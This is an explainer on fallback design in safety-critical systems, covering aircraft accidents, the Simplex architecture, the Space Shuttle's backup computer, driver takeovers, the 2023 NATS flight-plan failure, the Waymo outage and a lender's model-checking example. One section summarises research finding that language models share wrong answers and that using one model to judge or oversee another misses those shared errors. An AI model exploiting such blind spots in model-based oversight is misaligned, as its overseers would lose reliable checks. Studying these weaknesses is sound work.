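The frozen sensors were one of several causes. The crew had no training for such checks and did this one at about 3,000 feet, although Airbus's manual specified 14,000. As the aircraft slowed, its stabiliser moved to the full nose-up position. When the captain applied full thrust to recover, the engines pushed the nose up further, and the crew lost control.

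The stall warning came at close to the correct angle, which indicated to the BEA that the third sensor was working. The warning evidently still responded to that sensor, but the protection had failed. When two faulty sensors agree, comparing all three makes the only working one look faulty. *A321, en-route, near Pamplona Spain, 2014* describes a case in which a flight control computer rejected data from the third unit because its sensor, which had not frozen, differed from the other two. The commander then had to hold the sidestick two-thirds of the way back to keep the aircraft level.

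A different comparison did reveal the problem on flight 888T. One computer estimated the aircraft's weight from the angle of attack, and another calculated it from the take-off weight and the fuel used. The results differed, so a cockpit display showed a message to check the weight, but no one noticed it. This comparison worked because the second calculation did not use the angle-of-attack sensors. However, the message mentioned only weight, so even an attentive crew would have had to work out that the sensors were at fault.

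### Language models that make the same mistakes

Interest in N-version programming has revived because large language models can now write extra versions of a program cheaply, as The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes. Developers also use one language model to check another's answers. Both practices help only to the extent that the models make different mistakes.

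*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. It used two public collections of results, one from the company Hugging Face, covering 349 models and 12,032 questions, and one from Stanford's Helm, covering 71 models and 14,042 questions. On Helm, pairs of models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among three wrong answers. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which had ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

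These figures show how often a comparison would miss an error when both models are wrong. They are not values of ρ, because they cover only questions that both models got wrong. If two models were both wrong on 2.6% of four-option questions and gave the same answer on 60% of those, a comparison would miss the errors on about 1.6% of all questions and catch those on the other 1%. Some of the matching may come from the questions, since one wrong option is often more tempting than the rest, but the comparison misses matching errors whatever their cause.

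Models from the same company gave the same wrong answer more often, by 6.6 percentage points on the Hugging Face questions and 2.2 on Helm. Sharing a base architecture added 7.6 points on the Hugging Face questions. After allowing for these factors, more accurate models still had more errors in common. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both missed, although the researchers knew of no public statement linking the two. Buying from two companies is therefore weak evidence that the models are different.

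*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as capability rises, using a measure that adjusts for the agreement expected by chance. Comparing models' answers could therefore become less useful as the models improve. Suppose, for illustration, that each model's error rate falls from 5% to 3% while the correlation between their errors rises from 0.2 to 0.6. The two models would then agree on the wrong answer in 1.8% of yes-or-no cases, up from 1.2%.

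Shared mistakes also distort grading. Kim and colleagues had some models judge other models' answers. A judge accepts a wrong answer if it would have made the same mistake, so the judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from their own company.

The researchers also simulated a job market in which each firm used a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had picked applicants at random, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. This suggests that an applicant turned down by one model gains much less from trying another than they would if the models' decisions were independent. The 20% is not a rate of shared error, though, because some of those applicants may have suited the job poorly.

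Neither study covers models released in 2026. The link between accuracy and shared errors suggests that newer models share more errors, but that is an extrapolation. Exam questions also differ from lending decisions, and most of the models tested have little in common with a credit-scoring model. The findings may not apply to lending, but the method of looking at the cases both models got wrong does.

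### Buying a second model as a check

Suppose the lender checks its credit-bureau model against a second model from another vendor. If both read the same bureau file and the bureau has attached someone else's default to the applicant, both models will agree on a low score. Using a second bureau does not help if one bank sent the same mistaken report to both. The bank-transaction model is more likely to expose the mistake because its input comes from a different source, as did the weight calculated from fuel on flight 888T.

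Models can also share errors through their training. If both vendors trained on loans to similar customers, the same kinds of applicants will be rare in both sets of training data, and both models will have difficulty assessing them. Two products from one vendor may also share data preparation and code. Ensemble disagreement scores compare several retrained copies of one model, which usually share all these sources of error. Before buying, the lender should list the data sources behind each model and assume that comparing the models offers little protection against errors in any source they share.

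It would be a mistake for a lender to choose a second model because it disagrees least with the first. Suppose the existing model and two candidates are each wrong 5% of the time. One candidate's errors have a correlation of 0.5 with the existing model's, and the other's are independent of them. Out of 10,000 applications, pairing the existing model with the correlated candidate sends 475 to an underwriter and lets about 262 shared errors through, while pairing it with the independent candidate sends 950 and lets 25 through. With the independent candidate, the lender pays for about two additional referrals for each shared error it exposes, which is worthwhile if the underwriter usually decides those cases correctly.

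The correlation between models' errors is harder to measure for loans than for exam questions. If a sound borrower unexpectedly falls ill and defaults, every model that approved the loan appears wrong, though none was faulty. Repayment records therefore make the models' errors look more correlated than they are. The records also leave out everyone the lender declined.

The lender can avoid both difficulties by planting errors. It can insert a false default into copies of bureau files, or swap the bank records of two applicants, and count how often the two models then disagree. If both scores fall, the comparison gives no protection against that kind of fault. But the test covers only faults that someone thought to plant. In their reply, Knight and Leveson cite a study of eight program versions in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults behind shared failures. They suggest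 that people who write tests probably overlook the same things as people who write programs.

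## Choosing a fallback state

When components disagree, the system often has to act without knowing which is right. Designers have five main options, which they often combine.

| Option | What must still work | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Whatever does the stopping, such as brakes | People are unsafe, or lose something they need, while the system is stopped |
| Hold the last output | Nothing new, but the last output must have been right | The situation changes and the output does not |
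| Continue with less authority | The remaining functions | The system cannot make a large correction when it needs one |
| Switch to a simpler controller | That controller and its inputs | The switch comes too late, or the simpler controller reads the same bad data |
| Call a person | Someone alert, with enough time and information | No one responds, or the person misjudges the problem |

The aircraft described earlier used several of these fallbacks. The A330's computers kept using the last good angle-of-attack reading for 1.2 seconds, which does little harm if the true angle barely changes in that time. The redesigned 737 MAX disables MCAS when its angle-of-attack sensors disagree, while its other controls keep working.

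A designer chooses among the options by estimating the harm each would do under each fault that might explain the disagreement. Suppose a driverless car has two obstacle detectors and only one reports an object ahead. Let q be the probability that the object is real. Braking hard does harm S whether or not the object is real, because a car behind may run into the braking car. Driving on does harm C, but only if the object is real. Braking therefore does less expected harm when q exceeds S/C. On a quiet street, hitting the object might be 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop, so the car should brake if q exceeds 0.1%. On a crowded motorway, it might be only 20 times as bad, which raises the threshold to 5%.

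A fallback also has to work without the component that may have failed. A car with a faulty side camera can brake in its lane, but it can't safely cross two lanes to reach the shoulder. On Qantas flight 72, the second computer was a poor fallback because it read the same faulty data unit as the first.

### Why a train can stop and an aircraft cannot

A stationary train needs only its brakes and a signal that holds back the train behind to stay safe, and its passengers can tolerate the delay. Railway engineers can therefore design trains so that a fault itself stops them. In the usual air brake, a loss of pressure in the pipe that runs along the train applies the brakes, so a burst hose stops the train without a computer having to diagnose the problem. Stopping is not always the safest response, since a train on fire in a tunnel is usually better off driving out.

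Every fallback for an aircraft in the air must include some way of flying. Spacecraft differ in whether they can safely go without control for a while. Tomayko (1988), in *Computers in Spaceflight*, a history of NASA's onboard computers, contrasts the Skylab space station with the Space Shuttle. Skylab had two computers but ran only one at a time. If it failed, the other started up and resumed its work using data from a small shared memory. Skylab could tolerate this delay because it could drift out of its intended orientation for a while without serious danger. The Shuttle could not tolerate such a delay, so its computers had to run simultaneously and stay in step.

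### The Simplex architecture

For a machine that cannot simply stop, designers often keep a simpler controller in reserve. Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, set out a general form of this idea in 2001 under the title "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw (2008), a doctoral thesis supervised by Sha, describes his Simplex architecture as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. It works as follows:

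1. A complex controller normally runs the machine. It performs well, but no one has proved that it is safe.
2. A simple controller, whose behaviour engineers have verified, stands ready.
3. A monitor, called the decision module, checks the machine's state at short intervals.
4. If the complex controller might take the machine beyond the point from which the simple controller could recover, the decision module switches to the simple controller.

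The fourth step is the hard one, because the switch must happen before anything has visibly gone wrong. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) calls a state recoverable if the simple controller can take over in that state and keep the machine within its safety limits from then on. Many states are within the limits but not recoverable. For example, a car driving at motorway speed towards a wall one metre away has not hit it yet, but can no longer stop in time.

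Suppose a vehicle is moving towards an obstacle at 20 metres per second, and its simple controller can only brake, at 5 metres per second squared. It needs 40 metres to stop, using the formula v²/2a, where v is speed and a is the braking rate. The decision module must switch to the simple controller before the vehicle is that close, because the module checks only at intervals and the complex controller might accelerate in between. If the module checks every tenth of a second and the vehicle can accelerate at 2 metres per second squared, the vehicle could travel 2 metres and reach 20.2 metres per second by the next check. It would then need 40.8 metres to stop, so the module must switch about 42.8 metres from the obstacle. If it checked only once a second, it would have to switch at about 69 metres.

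*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* uses the same reasoning. Its decision module predicts what would happen if the complex controller ran for one more interval and the simple controller then took over. For a machine with several changing quantities, the recoverable states can form an ellipsoid defined by xᵀPx < 1, where x lists the quantities, such as position and speed, and P is a matrix that depends on the simple controller's settings. The value of xᵀPx is zero at the state the simple controller steers towards, and a value near 1 means that the machine is close to leaving the recoverable region.

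Simplex avoids some of the difficulty with N-version programming. In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of slides on Sha's article, Foo reports Sha's argument that reliability depends less on diverse components than on a simple, reliable core. The simple controller does not have to make different mistakes from the complex one if it makes almost none. However, *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* points out that the original design protects only against faults in the complex controller. If the decision module reads a faulty speed sensor, it will put the boundary in the wrong place.

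The boundary also depends on assumptions about the world. If rain halves the vehicle's braking, the vehicle needs 80 metres to stop. If the switch happened 42.8 metres from the obstacle, the vehicle would hit it at about 13.6 metres per second. A designer can assume the worst road surface, but then the simple controller will take over often and the complex one will be of little use. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) still treats this as the central problem. Engineers can derive switching formulas in advance, store a precomputed safe region, or have the machine verify each command at run time. All three involve a trade-off between computing time and caution.

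The idea also works outside control engineering when checking an answer is easier than finding it. A program can let a fast but unproven routine sort a list, check that the result is in order and has the same items, and fall back on a slow, proven routine if the check fails. A lender can't use Simplex to predict whether an applicant will repay, because no check at the time of the decision can show whether a model's prediction is right. The lender can still check that a proposed loan stays within fixed limits on size and on repayments relative to income.

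### Run-time assurance

Aviation engineers call the wider family of such methods run-time assurance, because the evidence of safety comes partly from monitoring the system in use. The US standards organisation ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) applies it mainly to drones with components that lack conventional certification, including machine-learning software. Its safety monitor and switch correspond to Simplex's decision module, and its one or more recovery functions correspond to the simple controller. It adds an input manager that checks incoming data before the monitor or any recovery function uses it.

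ASTM separates the outer bounds, which the aircraft must never cross, from a trigger threshold inside them. In the braking example, the obstacle is the outer bound and 42.8 metres is the threshold. The space between them must leave room for the whole recovery, which includes noticing the problem, starting the recovery function and carrying out the manoeuvre. A wider space causes more false alarms, so ASTM recommends that the designer specify an acceptable rate. The designer should also prevent rapid switching between the normal and recovery functions.

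If several recovery functions are available, the monitor needs a rule for choosing among them. ASTM suggests choosing the function with the lowest-risk outcome. The scheme protects only against situations that a monitor can detect and a recovery function can handle. A monitor that detects ice on the wings does not help if no recovery function can fly an iced aircraft.

In ASTM's main example, the machine is the fallback for the person, which reverses their usual roles. An automatic ground collision avoidance system, which the US Air Force uses on its F-16s, leaves the pilot in control until the aircraft is about to hit the ground. It then takes over, performs a predefined roll and pull (*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, 2021), and returns control once the flight path is clear. The pilot is the component without proof of safety, since even a licensed pilot may become disoriented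 or lose consciousness.

ASTM also allows a person to serve as the recovery function, but it requires evidence that every recovery function is dependable. It acknowledges in the F-16 example that a licence does not fully cover the ways people fail. By that reasoning, a designer who makes a person the fallback needs evidence that the person can do the job in the time available.

### The Space Shuttle's fifth computer

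During ascent and descent, four of the Shuttle's five main computers ran identical software. According to Tomayko, voting took place at the actuators that moved the control surfaces, where three healthy computers could physically overpower a faulty one. The computers also exchanged a summary of their latest outputs 6.25 times a second. After three mismatches in a row, which took about half a second, the others declared the mismatched computer failed and the system alerted the crew.

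The crew then had to switch off the failed computer by hand. NASA provided no automatic shutdown, because a software fault common to all four computers could have shut them all down.

Projections for aircraft with computerised controls suggested that computer failures would cause a loss three times in a million flights with three computers, but only four times in a billion with four. But the Shuttle's four primary computers would all share any mistake in their software. NASA at first planned no backup, according to its *Space Shuttle Avionics System*. It changed its mind because it was concerned about such a mistake and about the complexity of keeping four computers tightly synchronised. It loaded the fifth computer with separately written software that could complete the ascent or bring the Shuttle home. Johnson's *Space Shuttle General Purpose Computer (GPC) Case Study* notes that a different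 company wrote this software, and that the backup followed the primary computers' data so that it would be ready to take over. An astronaut engaged it by pressing a button on either of the forward hand controllers.

An early proposal for the Shuttle had the backup take over automatically. Tomayko reports that the designers abandoned this because a software fault could have triggered the switch too soon. Voting could not have settled a conflict between the primary computers and the backup, because a software mistake would have made all four primary computers vote the same way. An automatic switch would have needed another program to choose between the primary system and the backup, and a mistake in that program could have taken control from a healthy system during ascent. The crew could use other evidence, such as whether the Shuttle was leaving its course, but they might have had very little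 time to do so.

Tomayko reports that NASA's John Garman, a leading figure in the Shuttle's onboard software, believed that adding the backup system had probably harmed the overall system. He felt that it took pressure off the primary system's developers, because the crew's survival no longer depended on their software alone. The two systems also scheduled their work differently, and connecting them forced compromises in the primary software. This is Garman's opinion rather than a measurement, but his first worry also applies to the lender if its model builders start to rely on underwriters to catch their mistakes.

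### Cars that hand over or stop

When an automated vehicle cannot continue its trip, it should reach a stable, stopped state, which engineers call a minimal risk condition. Some places are much worse for stopping than others.

UN Regulation 157, in force since January 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane while the driver attends to something else. The system must handle every situation while it is active, including failures, according to the text reproduced by MarkLines, an automotive data service. When it needs the driver, it issues a takeover request, which the regulation calls a transition demand. If the driver does not respond, the car slows to a stop, but it must wait at least ten seconds after the request before it starts slowing, unless there is a severe failure.

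Those ten seconds require a fail-operational system. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2021), the regulation has allowed speeds of up to 130 kilometres an hour since January 2023. At that speed, a car covers 361 metres in ten seconds. Braking at 4 metres per second squared, the regulation's normal upper limit for this manoeuvre, takes another nine seconds and 163 metres. A system that requests help because its sensors disagree may therefore have to drive more than half a kilometre without receiving it.

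On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted rules that also cover cars with no driver. These are a Global Technical Regulation, which countries write into their own law, and UN Regulation 185, under which countries recognise each other's approvals. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) forecast that both would take effect in about a month. But a United Nations (2026) notice gives countries six months to object to Regulation 185, which the UN received on 28 July, so it cannot take effect before late January 2027.

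The new rules distinguish automated driving features that rely on a "fallback user", who must take over when asked, from those that do not, according to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, an article by a vehicle-security company. The system must verify that the fallback user is ready before it transfers control. If that person is missing or does not respond, the car must bring itself to what the rules now call a mitigated risk condition. Sidley's *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026), a law firm's review, found no quantitative performance requirements in the draft global regulation, which suggests that the draft has no counterpart to the ten seconds in Regulation 157.

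The rules also leave open where the car should stop. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises proposed guidance under which the car should be fully stopped with its parking brake on, whether in its lane, on the shoulder, off the highway or in the nearest parking spot. These places differ greatly in danger. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records an April 2026 comment in which the engineering society SAE pointed out that the draft required manufacturers to report a failure to reach this stopped condition, but not a stop in an unsafe place, which the draft did not define. Under such a rule, a stop on a railway crossing would count as a successful fallback.

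### Where waiting is cheap

A designer in any field can begin by asking whether there is a state in which waiting does little harm, and who bears that harm. A train can stop and wait, though its passengers are delayed. The Shuttle had no such state during ascent. A car stopped in a motorway lane can wait for help, but the drivers coming up behind bear much of the risk. A lender can leave an application undecided at little cost to itself while the applicant loses a house, and an exchange that halts trading leaves some investors unable to sell.

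The choice of fallback also depends on how long the wait lasts. If waiting does harm w per hour and someone needs t hours to settle the disagreement correctly, waiting is better than continuing only if w × t is less than the expected harm from continuing. Suppose the expected harm from continuing is £100 and each hour of delay costs the customer £5. Waiting makes sense if a reviewer will settle the case within 20 hours. A three-day queue would cost the customer £360, so the system would need a different fallback or more reviewers.

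## Handing over to people: time, information and capacity

Calling a person works as a fallback only if the person has time to act and enough information to see what is wrong. A team that serves many vehicles or cases also needs the capacity to answer calls that arrive at the same time. A system can meet one condition and fail another. For example, the pilots of Air France flight 447 had more than four minutes to act but never worked out what was happening to their aircraft.

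### Air France flight 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 with 228 people on board was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at about 35,000 feet over the Atlantic. The captain went to rest and left two copilots in the cockpit. About eight minutes later, the airspeed readings became inconsistent, probably because ice crystals had blocked the speed probes, according to the BEA's accident report.

The aircraft's computers then responded as designed. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, they rejected the speed data, disconnected the autopilot and automatic thrust, and changed to a lower control law, the set of rules for turning a pilot's sidestick movements into movements of the control surfaces. This lower law, called alternate law, gives less protection against a stall. Within moments, the copilots had lost reliable speed readings, the autopilot and some stall protection.

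| Time after the autopilot disconnected | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | One copilot takes control and pulls the nose up. The stall warning sounds briefly twice. |
| 11 seconds | The other copilot says "we've lost the speeds". |
| 31 seconds | The left-hand speed display is correct again. |
| 46 seconds | The stall warning starts again and sounds for 54 seconds. The flying pilot applies full thrust and keeps pulling the nose up. |
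| About 1 minute | All three speed displays agree, at 185 knots. |
| 1 minute 37 seconds | The captain returns. Within seconds, the speed readings become invalid and the stall warning stops. |
| About 2 minutes 12 seconds | The flying pilot lowers the nose. The speeds become valid and the stall warning returns. |
| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The aircraft hits the sea. |

The left-hand display was wrong for only 29 seconds, and the aircraft had been flying steadily before the fault. The procedure for unreliable airspeed gives pitch and thrust settings that keep the aircraft flying safely until the readings return, but neither copilot called for it. The aircraft climbed about 3,000 feet and lost speed. Forty-four seconds after the disconnection, the flying pilot had lowered the nose to about 6 degrees and stopped the rolling, so recovery was still close. Two seconds later the stall warning started,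 and he pulled the nose up, although a pilot has to lower it to get out of a stall.

The crew had poor information. In the first 20 seconds, the second copilot read out messages about the loss of automatic thrust and the change of control law. Both were consequences of the disagreement between the speed readings, so the crew had to work back to the cause.

The stall warning was also misleading. It stopped during the worst of the stall, when the wing met the air at more than 40 degrees and the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. It returned when the pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do. No one can know how much this influenced him, but a pilot who trusted the warning could have concluded that lowering the nose was a mistake.

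If the underwriter's screen shows only "referred", the underwriter has to work out from the file why the models disagreed. A lender can avoid this fairly easily by showing both models' estimates and the inputs behind the difference, such as a bank record with no salary since March. The screen should also show whether the system has referred many similar cases in the past hour, which would be a likely sign of faulty data.

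### Bainbridge's argument

Neither copilot had been trained to fly the A330 by hand at high altitude, according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*. The autopilot normally flew the plane at that height, so they had little chance to learn on the job.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 in "Ironies of Automation", an article mainly about industrial plants. Designers automate a process partly because they consider people unreliable, but they leave people the tasks they can't work out how to automate. The operator spends most of the time watching a process that seldom goes wrong, and has to take over when it does.

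Bainbridge argued that this arrangement erodes the abilities it depends on. Manual skills fade without practice, so an experienced operator who has only monitored the process for years may control it clumsily. An operator who has just taken over must also find out what the process has been doing and what it is likely to do next, which someone already running it by hand would know. Because people usually take over when something is wrong, they need more skill than normal operation requires. She concluded that the most successful automatic systems may need the greatest investment in training, since their operators get the least practice.

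She argues from how people learn and remember, and one accident cannot prove her right. Her argument counts against the common design assumption that a person who could once do a task remains available to do it. It is not a case against automation, which may prevent far more emergencies than it makes harder to handle.

The lender's underwriters face a milder version of this problem. If the models decide 95% of applications, the underwriters see only the unusual 5% and may lose their sense of what an ordinary application looks like. The lender could send them a random sample of ordinary files, much as airlines send pilots to simulators, but reviewing those files would take time away from the referred cases.

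### How long drivers take

Researchers have measured takeovers most often in driving. In a 2019 meta-analysis of 129 studies, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues found that drivers took roughly three seconds on average to resume control from an automated car. Drivers took longer if they were holding a phone or tablet or looking away from the road. They were faster if the situation was urgent, if they had already done a takeover in the same experiment, or if the request came as a sound or vibration and not only on a screen.

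Designers have to allow for slow drivers, so the average time is a poor guide. The meta-analysis found that conditions with longer average times also had more variation between drivers. In a simulator experiment by Eriksson and Stanton (2017), 26 drivers under no time pressure took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over. UN Regulation 157 lets a car start slowing down ten seconds after its request, so the car could already be braking when the slowest driver took over. Drivers would probably have responded faster to an urgent request, but people in a simulator expect something to happen, and a driver two hours into a dull journey may not.

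People can also take over the controls well before they regain stable control. In another simulator study, published in 2014, Merat and colleagues found that drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering after the automation handed over. A test that measures only the time until the driver touches the wheel misses most of that period. By that measure, the handover on flight 447 would count as nearly instant, because the copilot said "I have the controls" almost as soon as the autopilot disconnected.

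### A flight plan that stopped two computers

Underwriters usually have time to think and can look things up. They are more likely to struggle with the number of cases, as the UK's air traffic control provider, NATS, did on 28 August 2023. Its main and backup computers for processing flight plans ran the same software, and one plan stopped both in about 20 seconds.

The software searched each plan for the points where the flight would enter and leave UK airspace. For a flight from Los Angeles to Paris, it took the code DVL, for Deauville in France, as the exit point, according to the Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024). But in the plan the airline had filed, DVL meant Devil's Lake in North Dakota, so the flight appeared to leave UK airspace before entering it. The main computer disconnected itself to avoid sending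 corrupt data to controllers. The backup then took over, received the same plan and disconnected itself too.

Staff then had to enter flight plans by hand. They could enter about 60 an hour, while the computers typically processed about 800 an hour at busy times. Staff had seven terminals because NATS had sized the manual system for the few plans that the computers normally rejected.

Controllers still had four hours of stored flight data, but it became less accurate as aircraft changed speed or route. The staff used their limited capacity mainly to update data for flights already in the air, while NATS and Eurocontrol, which manages air traffic flow across Europe, restricted departures. They limited traffic through UK airspace to 360 flights an hour from 11:00 and had reduced the limit to 30 by 13:00.

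Automatic processing did not resume until 14:27, nearly six hours after the failure, partly because the failed plan stayed at the front of the queue. Each time engineers reconnected the system, it received the plan again and shut down. The error log did not identify the plan, according to NATS. After remote attempts failed, the specialist on call needed an hour and a half to reach the site from home. NATS contacted the manufacturer more than four hours into the incident, and the manufacturer estimated that its engineers found the solution within 30 minutes.

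The review panel found no safety incidents caused directly by the failure. The fallback kept aircraft safe by grounding many of them, but it affected over 700,000 passengers and probably cost between £75 million and £100 million in total.

In June 2024, NATS found that the original 2018 version of the software would have sent this plan to a person and continued with the others instead of shutting down. The manufacturer left out the check that made this possible when it rewrote the software in 2021. NATS defended the shutdown by arguing that the software could not determine whether one plan or many were affected, but the panel still thought that the system should have been able to set the plan aside. The system could meet NATS's concern by setting aside a single bad plan but stopping if several failed in a short time.

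### Robotaxis waiting for an answer

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and put traffic lights out across the city. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But a car sometimes asks a remote agent to confirm that it can go. According to Waymo's account of the event, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in these requests created a backlog.

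Waymo told California's utilities regulator that after a car asks for confirmation, it waits until an agent answers. The backlog therefore left cars standing in the street. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo vehicles operated in the affected area for at least part of the time. According to Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, city officials cited company data showing nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes, an average of almost two per vehicle.

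People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, according to *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, an account of a city hearing published by San Francisco's transportation authority (SFCTA). At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires. The city's dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and emergency staff once waited 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

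In February 2026, about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43 vehicles, according to Waymo (2026). That is enough if cars rarely need help, but not if many need it at once. If 829 cars asked for help at the same moment and each request took an agent one minute, the last car would wait about 12 minutes, even with all 70 agents working only on San Francisco. The real requests were more spread out, but many cars could ask again at the next traffic signal without power.

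Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon University engineer who studies automated vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that the problem appeared to be an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. But the backlog may not explain every stoppage, since more agents would not have helped a car that could not reach them. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions* reports that mobile connections failed and cars lost contact with the company.

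Waymo said it was giving its cars more information about power cuts. It can now send a message to the whole fleet during a regional outage, so that cars can cross dark intersections without sending a request to staff. The company told the hearing that it had created a system for prioritizing problems, but declined to say when it would increase its capacity to respond. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how large a surge the new arrangements could handle.

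### Why referrals arrive together

Suppose the lender receives 2,000 applications an hour and its models disagree on 5% of them, which sends 100 an hour to underwriters. Its 20 underwriters can each clear six cases an hour, or 120 in total, so they have about a sixth of their time to spare.

If referrals were independent, this margin would be comfortable. The hourly number would vary around 100 with a standard deviation of about 10. It would exceed 120 in only about one hour in 50, and the small excess would soon clear.

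Suppose a bank changes the format of its records and the bank-transaction model misreads them. The models disagree on 40% of applications for two hours, until an engineer fixes the problem. The system refers 1,600 cases in that time and the underwriters, who clear 120 an hour, review 240, leaving 1,360. Afterwards, 100 new referrals arrive each hour, so the backlog shrinks by only 20 an hour and takes 68 hours to clear. If the lender receives and reviews applications for eight hours a day, that is eight and a half working days.

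When referrals average 100 an hour, chance alone would practically never produce 800. As with common-cause failures, surges like this happen because the cases share something, such as a data feed, a software release or a power cut. Accounts departments can face a similar overload when a change in a supplier's records makes many invoices fail to match at once. The lender can learn from a year of quiet weeks how often ordinary cases conflict, but almost nothing about how many reviewers it would need in a surge.

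Most of the applicants who wait were not referred because of the fault. In the 68 hours after the repair, another 6,800 ordinary referrals join the queue behind the original backlog. If underwriters take cases in order, someone referred just before the repair waits about 11 hours, and someone referred a day later waits more than seven hours.

The cause of a surge can also create further work or slow the people doing it. When flights are disrupted, airlines change more flight plans to find other routes and times, which adds to the manual entries. In San Francisco, some stationary robotaxis blocked others. Bryant Walker Smith, who studies the law of automated driving, wrote in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that a poor system for assigning requests can produce delays that spiral beyond what a staff shortage would cause. He was partly speculating about what had happened at Waymo, but if one car blocks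 three others, an agent who responds to those three first can't free any of them.

### Ways to limit the backlog

**Reserve staff.** To keep up with 800 referrals an hour, the lender would need 134 underwriters, 114 more than it has. Most would have little to do in an ordinary week, and by Bainbridge's reasoning they would be out of practice when needed. A smaller reserve would still help, because the speed of recovery depends on the team's spare capacity. Ten extra underwriters, called in when the fault ends, would increase total capacity by half and spare capacity fourfold, from 20 cases an hour to 80, which would clear the backlog in 17 hours.

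NATS estimated that processing 80% of the computers' volume of flight data by hand would require about 200 more staff in the busiest seven months of the year, at a cost of £10.75 million a year. If these staff could prevent the whole loss from a failure like the one in 2023, they would pay for themselves as long as such failures happened at least once every seven to nine years. They would probably prevent only part of the loss, and NATS argued that so much manual entry would introduce too many errors. The review panel agreed that the expense was not justified. However, airlines and passengers bore most of the loss, so NATS's own budget is a poor measure of what the extra staff would be worth.

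In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, calls for federal regulation to ensure that robotaxis have backup remote operations in a catastrophic failure. The case for this is stronger than the case for extra flight-plan staff, because a stopped robotaxi may block a fire engine, whereas most of the delayed flights were waiting at airports.

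**Faster repair.** Each hour the lender's fault lasts adds 680 cases to the backlog and 34 hours to the recovery. Fixing the fault in 30 minutes would leave 340 cases, which the existing team could clear in 17 hours. A team with ten extra underwriters would need the same time to clear the full backlog. An alarm on the referral rate could alert an engineer within minutes. The system handles about 33 applications a minute and normally refers one or two of them, but during the fault it would refer about 13.

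The lender should also run the queued cases through the models again once the data is correct. Only about one in eight of the referrals during the fault would have happened without it, so about 170 of the 1,360 cases left would still need an underwriter. The team could clear those in eight and a half hours. This works only if the system has recorded which data each decision used.

**Priority rules.** Handling urgent cases first can reduce harm, even though the amount of work stays the same. Suppose a tenth of the referred applicants will lose a house if they wait overnight. Even during the fault, only 80 of these urgent cases arrive each hour, and the team can handle 120, so none of them has to wait long. The longest wait for other applicants rises only slightly, from about 11 hours to a little over 12. NATS similarly put airborne flights first.

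The lender has to decide what counts as urgent before the surge, and the system must identify those cases without a person reading every file. The rule stops helping if too many applicants qualify as urgent. It would also fail if the urgent cases were the ones with missing data, because the system would rank them wrongly.

The lender can throttle intake, accepting fewer applications until the fault is fixed. At a 40% referral rate, its underwriters can keep up with 300 applications an hour, so the other 1,700 arriving each hour would have to wait. After two hours, the lender would have held back 3,400 applications. Once the data is correct, those applications would produce only 170 referrals. Throttling therefore prevents most of the unnecessary review, although some applicants may go to another lender.

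Restrictions have to start early. NATS first formally contacted Eurocontrol about restrictions more than two hours after its computers failed. Airlines and airports told the review panel that an earlier warning would have let them prepare, while NATS worried that warnings about short-lived problems would themselves cause disruption. Waymo's service was still running at 4 p.m. on the day of the power cut and paused at 6 p.m., according to Mass Transit's *CA* (2026), a reprinted newspaper report. By then many cars were already in the affected streets, and refusing new passengers could not remove them.

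An **automatic default** lets the system decide a case itself if no one answers in time or the queue grows too long. Waymo's message to its fleet is an example, since it lets cars treat dark signals as four-way stops without confirmation. Waymo had some evidence to support this default, because its cars had already crossed thousands of dark signals that day. But it did not say how many of those crossings an agent had confirmed, or how often agents told a car not to go.

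A lender could collect that evidence in advance by recording how often underwriters change the decision that the default would have made. But that rate might be different in a surge. If underwriters confirm 98% of proposed approvals in an ordinary week, that figure is little guide to approvals based on misread bank records. A default also repeats any mistake across the whole queue. Approving all 1,360 applications could be expensive for the lender, and declining them could harm hundreds of sound applicants. Overloaded underwriters may in effect create their own default by accepting whatever the system proposes, which is a form of automation bias.

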